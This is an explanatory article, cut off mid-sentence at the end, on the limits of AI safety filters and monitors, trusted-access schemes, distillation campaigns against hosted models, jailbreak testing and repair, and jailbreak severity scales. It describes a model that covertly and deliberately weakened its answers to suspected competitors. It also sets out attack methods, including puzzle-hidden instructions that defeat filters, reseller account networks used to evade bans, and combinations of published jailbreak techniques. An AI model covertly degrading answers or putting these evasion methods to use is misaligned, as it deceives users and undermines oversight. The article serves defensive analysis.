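Filtering would still have limits even if everyone agreed on exactly what to forbid. Suppose a model must never write a program that deletes a user's files. It might write one that runs a long calculation and deletes the files only if the calculation finishes. The filter would then have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this for every program.

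*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) turns this into a general result. It assumes that a model could produce any finite text. Under that assumption, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text is forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that never misses a forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted ones.

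The infinitely many mistakes could all involve bizarre programs that nobody would request, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use. Real answers also have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them. In principle, a list of which ones to block would be a perfect filter, though it could be unimaginably long.

AI agents carry out actions as well as write text, and a host can monitor those actions. It can't always predict whether a program will delete a file, but it can watch the program run and stop the deletion when the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues show that such monitoring can enforce a rule exactly, provided that the rule names the forbidden actions and the monitor detects every one. A monitor could therefore enforce "never delete this database" but not "never help a criminal", because no particular action corresponds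 to helping a criminal.

### What Ball and colleagues prove

Filters also have less computing power than the models they guard, since otherwise they would cost too much. Ball and colleagues ask whether this gap alone can defeat filters. Their main theorem covers filters that check the user's request. They prove that for any varied source of innocent requests, there exist a model and a source of harmful requests such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful requests from the innocent ones.

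The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In one well-known version, the creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get $n$ and asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

which is the remainder after squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and dividing by $n$. As far as anyone knows, a solver who lacks the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

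In a small example, $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. The solver squares 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, and gets 16. The creator knows the primes, so they can replace the exponent $2^{10} = 1024$ with its remainder after division by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, which is 4, and compute $2^4 = 16$ directly. With very large primes and a huge $t$, the solver's work could take hours while the creator's stays short.

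In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction behind such a puzzle and hides it in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking request. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter does not, so it can't tell the request from a harmless one.

This relies on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles have to exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. The filter has to be much faster than the model and unable to inspect the model while it runs. The most important assumption is that the model searches for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues built the model to do this and admit that its behaviour is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. Two further theorems show that even much more powerful filters fail if the model and the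 attacker share a secret or use a published key.

Checking the answer as well as the request removes much of the difficulty. If a hidden instruction asks for a nerve agent recipe and the model writes it in plain language, an answer classifier can recognise it. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about answers. For any model, they can construct a variant and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter, even one that runs longer than the model, can tell the harmful answers from the safe ones. In this construction, whether an answer is harmful depends on a puzzle that the filter can't solve. Harm might be somewhat similarly hard to detect in a business plan whose bad effects appear years later, but not in a weapon recipe.

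Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety, which follows if "guarantee" means stopping every possible attack on every possible model. The theorems don't establish how often a filter will fail on Claude or ChatGPT, or how much work an attack takes.

They also don't rule out filters with access to the model's internals, such as the linear probe in Anthropic's 2026 system. If a model has to solve a hidden puzzle before it can obey, some trace of the solution should appear in its activations, which the probe can read with little extra computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues on practical grounds that separate guard models miss a rich source of evidence because they lack access to the main model's internals. These are good reasons to use internal checks, but they don't prove that the checks work, since a simple probe might not detect the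 solution.

### Defence in depth

Developers respond to these limits by combining several imperfect safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safeguards and 14% with refusal training. Adding a request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an answer classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low because many testers, trying to get past the filters, had changed their questions so much that even an unrestricted model gave little harmful information.

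Several layers help most when they make different mistakes. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks independently, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same attacks, together they miss 10%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, and that the probe and classifier together caught more attacks than either alone. But they had trained both on similar data, so a gap in that data could still cause both to miss the same attacks.

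A partial block can also spoil a long project. In the 2025 test, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step of a project had a 60% chance of getting such an answer, the chance for all ten steps would be

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

Sharma and colleagues use a somewhat more elaborate version of this calculation to argue that their classifiers could greatly reduce the help available to a beginner. They call it illustrative, and it assumes that an attacker who succeeds on one step is no more likely to succeed on the next. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption, which is why their tests targeted such jailbreaks. A determined person could also look up some of the missing steps in a library.

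Reviewing conversations afterward can catch misuse that checking a single answer cannot. Ten requests from one account may each look harmless but together form a pattern, although someone who spreads them over ten accounts will be harder to spot. Review also requires someone to keep records. Anthropic is developing a system that lets business customers keep them, and until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data being retained.

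Glukhov and colleagues propose treating refusals and filtering as a computer security problem. Security engineers assume that some attacks will get through, and use access controls and monitoring to limit the damage. If someone asks a model for help testing a bank's defences, checking the tester's contract would do more to establish whether the request is legitimate than further classifier training.

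## Controlling who may use the model and how much

Most AI services ask new users for little more than an email address and a way to pay, so they can't check a tester's contract. Some now ask for much more before they unlock a model's riskier abilities.

### Why it matters who is asking

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes users who studied new compounds with Claude's help that could become either medicines or toxic agents. A classifier can't reliably identify which use someone intends, so Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

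The threshold formula for classifiers shows what such a programme changes. Take again the host that blocks anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Suppose one in 50 of the anonymous people who ask for a working exploit is an attacker. That is 2%, so the host blocks all 50. Now suppose the host vets them first, and the vetting admits all 49 professionals but only one attacker in a hundred. The expected share of attackers among the people admitted is

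$$\frac{0.01}{49 + 0.01} \approx 0.02\%$$

and the host should answer, although the wording of the request is the same. If one attacker in ten can get a vetted account, the share rises to 0.2% and the host should go back to blocking. Trusted access is therefore only worth having if the vetting is quite good.

### Accounts, quotas, regions and records

Requiring accounts lets the host revoke a user's access. Payment details and identity checks make it harder to open a replacement account after a ban, and a quota limits what a user can do before the host notices them.

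These controls all assume that the account's owner is the person using it. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a stolen API key, the password that a customer's software sends with each request. An identity check on the key's owner would not have stopped them.

Regional blocks are cruder. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military or other harmful uses. Access controls had failed to keep these users out, but working controls would mostly have stopped harmless research.

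Records let the host find misuse it missed at the time. Anthropic applied its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even to business customers who used the models through another company's cloud. It promised not to train on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's trusted access scheme for cybersecurity, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the first group at about 40 organisations. By June, according to TechSpot, there were about 150, and they had reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. The number of flaws found by such a small group is the best argument for giving defenders a less restricted model.

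Members could move to Mythos 5 in June. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so Anthropic can admit a new partner without training anything. It can also lift safeguards one subject at a time. In the biology programme it announced at the same launch, researchers get a version that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones, so a researcher who misuses the access gets no extra help with hacking.

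Anthropic chooses the members, mostly cyber defenders and companies that provide important software or infrastructure, and consults the US government about expanding the group. In June it was still planning a more systematic way for security organisations to apply.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI admits far more people but gives most of them less access. It started its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, then added higher tiers in April. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded the scheme again in August, under the name Daybreak, with two tiers called Blue and Red. A few days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because safety tests had shown critical hacking abilities.

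By November 2026 the rules that OpenAI published for its cybersecurity functions came to this:

| Access | Who can get it | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised cybersecurity models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with a separate approval |

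Blue members get fewer refusals from some less capable models, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says it is working on extending this to Astra.

An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. OpenAI turns off password sign-in for these accounts. It gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to comply. A security key makes an account much harder to steal or share remotely, but it can't stop the owner from typing in a stranger's requests.

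Organisations must explain what security work they do and which account they will use for it. OpenAI decides case by case, and a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, the extra abilities stay off until an administrator enables them for particular staff or projects. For GPT-6 Cyber, the organisation must also list the network addresses its requests will come from, so that a stolen API key alone isn't enough to gain access.

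Daybreak members may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI can't see that permission, so it relies on the applicant's honesty and on later review. Membership doesn't exempt customers from data retention, but they can arrange an exemption separately.

### The entry into Mythos Preview

A small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web summarised. The group, which met in a private chat channel about unreleased AI models, gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) adds that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group also used information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company.

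Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had so far seen no evidence that the access had affected Anthropic. Neither statement confirms that the access occurred, so the main evidence is the demonstration to Bloomberg, which is fairly good evidence. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but it had used the model regularly and still had access when Bloomberg published on 21 April.

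Such cases will probably recur as the schemes grow. If 150 organisations each let 20 people use a model, 3,000 people have access. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of an account, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 95%. The host can still close the account once it notices the problem.

### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5 for users it regards as potential competitors, through the hidden safeguard that weakened the model's help with building leading language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

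Anthropic reasoned that its terms already barred customers from building competing models with Claude, and that a technical limit would also stop people who ignored the terms. It worried about speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards.

Critics saw the policy as self-interested. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, pointed out that research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease can also include AI development.

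The secrecy made the small share of traffic less reassuring, because it gave every AI researcher, not just those in the 0.03%, some reason to distrust the model.

Anthropic apologised when it made the limit visible. In an explanation that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced, it said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. Anthropic also warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests. But few users would have noticed a false alarm in the hidden version, so few could have reported one.

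### How answers become training data

Anthropic's competitors can also gain from Claude by training their own models on its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student".

Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, traced the method to work by Google researchers in 2015 on image and speech recognition. In that version, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer. Customers of a hosted chatbot usually see only the words it chose, so today a developer commonly collects those words and fine-tunes the student on them. For a question $x$ and a teacher's answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$, the training reduces

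$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives a token a 10% chance, that token adds 2.3 to the total. Once the student gives it 80%, it adds only 0.22. Over many answers the student learns to write as the teacher would.

Answers that include the teacher model's reasoning are more useful for training, because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result. Leading hosts therefore hide most of the reasoning a model writes before answering. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's answers or write thousands of problems for the student to practise on.

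Companies routinely do all of this with their own models as teachers. Toner describes a broad view that outside researchers may do it too if they aren't building a commercial competitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) objects to competitors who do it secretly, on a large scale and against its terms.

They need many accounts because each account has a quota and may not last. If a developer wants $N$ answers, an account can send $q$ requests a day without standing out, and the host bans it after $d$ days, the number of accounts required is

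$$A = \frac{N}{q\,d}$$

Collecting ten million answers at 500 per account per day takes 2,000 accounts if each lasts ten days before it is banned, and 20,000 if each lasts one day. Faster bans can therefore make distillation much more expensive, though a developer who can create accounts cheaply may accept the extra cost.

### The February 2026 disclosures

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

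| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The companies reached Claude through resellers that controlled large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

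A single request revealed little. Anthropic's example is a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any office worker might write. The prompt looked suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A classifier that judges each conversation separately would miss this pattern, so the host has to compare accounts.

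Anthropic then traced the accounts to companies through network addresses and other technical data. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic published no account records that outsiders could check. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*). The fake accounts are also easier to condemn than the training itself. People in the industry had argued for years about where standard practice ends and fraud begins (Fortune, 2026).

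### From April to December

In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet agreed to share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, as FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reported. Sharing makes sense because a campaign that spreads its requests over several hosts may look small to each.

It didn't stop the largest campaign Anthropic has measured. Lawfare describes a letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. In its September misuse report, Anthropic counted over 151 million for May to July. The daily average was about 640,000 in the first period and 1.6 million in the second. The periods overlap, so some of the difference may come from better detection.

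At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 each. Moonshot's traffic was much harder to catch with a quota. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. If all 5,380 accounts in the network took part, each sent an average of fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many honest users send.

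Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the accusation official in September. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and two smaller companies, StepFun and Z.AI, of making distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies advise hosts to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share intelligence, and to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Altering answers is close to the hidden safeguard that Anthropic apologised for in June. It may be easier to justify against a network of fake accounts, but a host that mistakes a busy customer for a distiller would again be secretly giving that customer bad answers.

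Anthropic has also changed its API, which gives developers Claude's reasoning in encrypted form to send back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now rejects this reasoning if the conversation before it has changed. Honest developers also edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation, and they have to adapt their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning. The check started with API accounts created on or after 31 August, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, and covers every API account on the later models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several models, the reasoning also works only for the account that produced it or a linked one, which makes it harder to move a banned account's transcripts to a new account.

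IBTimes UK reported that by October, Anthropic had early evidence that its defences had cut distillers' data collection by 90–99%. Anthropic often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. Both figures come from the company and cover only Claude. Anonymous sources told The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's defences were looser. Nobody has published technical evidence for that claim, but OpenAI had announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users. It linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

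### How much capability distillation copies

Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a student can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about either subject. This is probably because better general reasoning helps with nearly everything. If this is right, filtering out dangerous topics doesn't prevent a distilled model from becoming dangerous. The distilled model also doesn't inherit the host's classifiers.

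Buying a model's answers costs little compared with training a leading model from scratch. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens. At \$25 per million tokens, roughly the price of Anthropic's Opus models at the time, the answers would cost about \$7.5 million. Long requests would add to the cost, and the developer would still need chips and a capable model to train on the answers.

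The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced computing. It is better at preserving selected skills in a smaller model. The documents show that distillation is widespread in Chinese industry, but not how much it contributed to the best Chinese models.

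The agencies don't give enough evidence for their stronger claim. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 only that August. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain some of the confusion, but the dates are wrong as written. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February also look small for the core of a company's strategy, though Anthropic could count only the ones it detected.

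Another approach is to look at how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months on dozens of tests, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Distillation could partly explain why the gap is so small, but so could talented researchers and more efficient training. A better test would be whether the gap widens once every major American host blocks most distillation, which hasn't happened yet if the Chinese labs just switched from distilling Claude to distilling Astra.

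Nathan Lambert, the author of Interconnects, found Anthropic's claims too opaque to be fully believable. He suspected that hosts couldn't fully prevent the extraction of reasoning without making their models much less intelligent, and he wanted them to admit it. Anthropic's October figures are some evidence against this, since Claude remained competitive after the new defences. But reducing 151 million exchanges by 90% would still leave 15 million, about as many as in all three February campaigns together.

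### Privacy, small users and foreigners

To catch distillation, a host has to look closely at what its customers do. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns businesses that Anthropic's retention rule brings safety monitoring close to possible government access. Anthropic's misuse report shows some of what a host can learn. Among the requests that Moonshot forwarded, Anthropic found an engineer's working passwords for several companies. It also found surveillance footage of one person in the Chinese city of Chengdu, uploaded by someone it thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Anthropic argues that such discoveries can help governments prepare for threats, but it could read an innocent company's secrets just as easily.

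People who avoid the host's checks by using a reseller may have even less privacy. Anthropic says resellers often save conversations without permission and sell them to AI companies as training data. Anthropic promises to log access and delete data on schedule, which seems to protect users better than no rules.

Strict admission is hardest on people without an employer to vouch for them. A freelance security researcher can get Daybreak Blue but can't apply for Red, so Astra doesn't refuse them any less often. Anthropic tightened its checks on student accounts, start-ups and security research programmes in February because fraudsters had exploited these routes most, but the same routes help honest people with little money. An individual tier with a physical key and a low quota is a sensible compromise, since a freelancer testing one client's website needs far fewer answers than a company training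 a rival model.

Quotas are less effective at solving the problem of foreign users. A low limit makes large-scale distillation expensive, but a state-backed hacker may need only a few good answers. A rule based on nationality or company ownership keeps out some of these hackers, along with many ordinary scientists and programmers, and gives all of them a reason to buy from resellers. The host then applies its identity checks, quotas and bans to a fake customer set up by the reseller, and knows less about the real user than if it had sold them a restricted account.

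## Testing the safeguards and repairing them

Someone with a reseller's account still has to get past the model's refusals and classifiers. The difficulty varies enormously between models, and the best way to measure it is to attack a model and see how long its safeguards last.

### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The easiest test is to send a model a list of harmful requests and count the refusals. This overstates the safety of most models, because determined attackers don't ask directly. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, compared the safety ratings of 39 models with their scores under jailbreak attacks, and all of them did worse under attack.

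A more useful measure is the time a skilled tester needs to find a universal jailbreak. Safes are rated similarly, by how many minutes a professional with good tools would need to break in. At the UK AI Security Institute, testers pose as attackers, and a universal jailbreak counts only if the answers it gets are about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on the first model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the second. The first jailbreak succeeded 98% of the time and the second 89%.

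Part of the gap comes from what attackers already knew. The ten minutes on the first model were spent exploiting a publicly known weakness, while the seven hours on the second were spent developing a new and complex attack. If somebody published the second attack, the next person might also need only minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop such an attack. It also cautions that an answer the model should have refused may still be wrong, or too difficult for a novice to use.

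The institute's other comparisons are just as lopsided:

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |
| The same model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The second row matters most for judging a developer's safety claims. A company can truthfully report that experts needed hours to jailbreak its model, even if they could do it in ten minutes on another subject. Extra classifiers often cover only one category of request, and biology is among the most heavily defended. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to block without annoying customers. Even within a category, the institute found some malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

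Using attacks from a public competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$, so ability accounts for less than 10% of the variation). A more capable model may be easier to attack if it can process material that the weaker classifier used alongside it can't. The effort a developer puts into its defences seems to matter much more than the model's ability. Anthropic, for instance, doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before its launch.

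The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Seven hours is also only a working day, which is not long for a serious attacker. The institute still thinks strong defences on the most capable models are worth having, because they delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and easy to get. Defenders can use that time to fix software or prepare in other ways.

### Results from 2026

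In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured the difficulty in dollars. Its testers combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into attacks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cyberattacks.

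| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over \$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over \$14,200 |

The two stronger models were at least 240 times as expensive to break as Grok. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that an attack on Grok that covered only cybersecurity cost \$24, and that a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks online in about fifteen minutes. xAI and Google could have defended against these attacks, since two competitors already had.

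The zeros need some care. If a fraction $q$ of such attacks worked on a model, the chance that 1,500 of them would all fail is

$$(1-q)^{1500}$$

which is about 5% when $q$ is 0.2%. So the test is good evidence that fewer than about one in 500 attacks of this kind work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It is much weaker evidence about attacks of a different kind, and FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, which a model can meet without being secure.

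*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI, so he had no reason to play down his own group's result. But FAR.AI has working relationships with companies it ranks, because it tests models for many developers before release.

In December, Gray Swan (2026), a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a broader public comparison called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. It launched with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with NVIDIA. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. A test that allows only one attempt per request would miss this weakness, which real attackers could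 find by trying repeatedly.

The tracker also covers prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that someone else's model will read. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Prompt injection is a different problem from a user trying to break a restriction, so Google's good result here doesn't offset its older model's poor result in FAR.AI's test. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and NVIDIA's poor score is some evidence of that.

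Software can now generate and try attacks with little human help, so a safeguard that would exhaust a human tester may fail sooner in practice than human testing suggests.

### From a report to a repair

A host must learn of a bypass before it can repair it. The report may come from the host's own testers, a customer, a rival or a government. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws to companies, for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its most important reporting channels around the clock.

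Next comes triage, in which staff try to reproduce the jailbreak, find out what else it unblocks and decide how urgent it is. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. A preliminary measure could be as crude as blocking a whole subject for a few days, which would annoy many honest users but give engineers time to build something more precise.

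A lasting repair usually requires retraining the classifier on variations of the technique. A single report is more useful when the repair generalises well. Google has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both views could be right about different jailbreaks, since some exploit a gap in the training data and others exploit an ability the model needs for ordinary work.

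The host then has to test again, checking that the new classifier stops the original attack, close variations of it, and older attacks that the old one stopped. The new classifier must also let ordinary traffic through, or the repair will do more harm than the bypass did. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with the US government so that officials can test them independently.

### How long the system stays open

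Suppose that a new bypass of some hosted model appears on average 30 days after the last repair, and that each takes 3 days to fix. The restriction is then open for

$$\frac{3}{30+3} \approx 9\%$$

of the time, or about 33 days a year. Those days come as eleven openings of three days each. Someone whose project needs the model's help for two uninterrupted weeks will never get it, while someone who needs one afternoon has eleven chances a year.

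The three-day figure assumes that the host learns of the bypass immediately. If attackers use it unnoticed for 27 days first, the bypass works for 30 days, and the restriction can be bypassed half the time. Cutting the repair from three days to one would only reduce that share to 48%, while learning of the bypass after 7 days instead of 27 would reduce it to 25%. A host in this position should spend its next million dollars on detecting bypasses sooner.

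Expert time fits into the same calculation. If a bypass takes $H$ hours of skilled work to find, and attackers together put in $W$ such hours a day, the next one appears after about

$$U = \frac{H}{W}$$

days. With ten skilled hours a day, an average of 30 days means that each bypass takes 300 hours. For a model that takes only seven hours, like the stronger one in the institute's comparison, the next bypass would appear in less than a day. With three-day repairs, that model would be open about 80% of the time. The 40-fold improvement was real, but it would leave such a model far from enforced against a group that kept trying.

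These formulas assume that attackers work at a steady pace and that every bypass is equally hard to find. The first bypasses are probably the easiest to find, so $H$ should rise as the host repairs them. It may fall again when the developer releases a new model or someone publishes a new attack technique.

### Grading a jailbreak

Security engineers grade software flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need one too, because developers will never eliminate them completely and need a way to decide which to deal with first.

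Anthropic published a draft in July 2026, after working on it with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
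|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools do the same, or an expert has to sort good output from bad |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the technique into a working attack | It takes great skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

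The first axis concerns skill in hacking and the third concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has already produced a dangerous new flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair is possible.

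Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and exposed a huge number of servers. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbroken model that finds it today gives an attacker nothing new, because every security scanner already detects it.

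In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework. Its four factors, as Kumari lists them in *Explained*, closely match Anthropic's. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum scores each factor from zero to three. It uses capability gain and capability scope to measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery to measure likelihood.

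The two frameworks differ most in how much weight they give capability gain. In Anthropic's draft, a zero for gain can end the scoring, but any higher score is just added to three others. In the Forum's framework, gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A well-known jailbreak that is easy to use for many kinds of attack but adds only slightly to existing tools could therefore get a fairly high total under Anthropic's draft, whereas the Forum's ceiling should keep its rating down. The top scores for gain also have different meanings. The Forum's three means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards, while Anthropic's four means that the output is on a par with a domain expert's or makes experts significantly faster.

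The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet and is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar and noted that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum. Nobody has confirmed that Anthropic helped with the second document.

On both scales, capability gain depends on what attackers can get elsewhere, including from other companies' models, so a careless developer lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks in everyone else's. If any attacker can break a capable model for \$58, getting the same help from Fable 5 hardly counts as a gain. This is a sensible way to measure additional risk, but if every host used it to decide what to repair, each could cite the others' models as a reason to leave the same vulnerability unrepaired.

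A scale from the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN avoids that by ignoring existing tools. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

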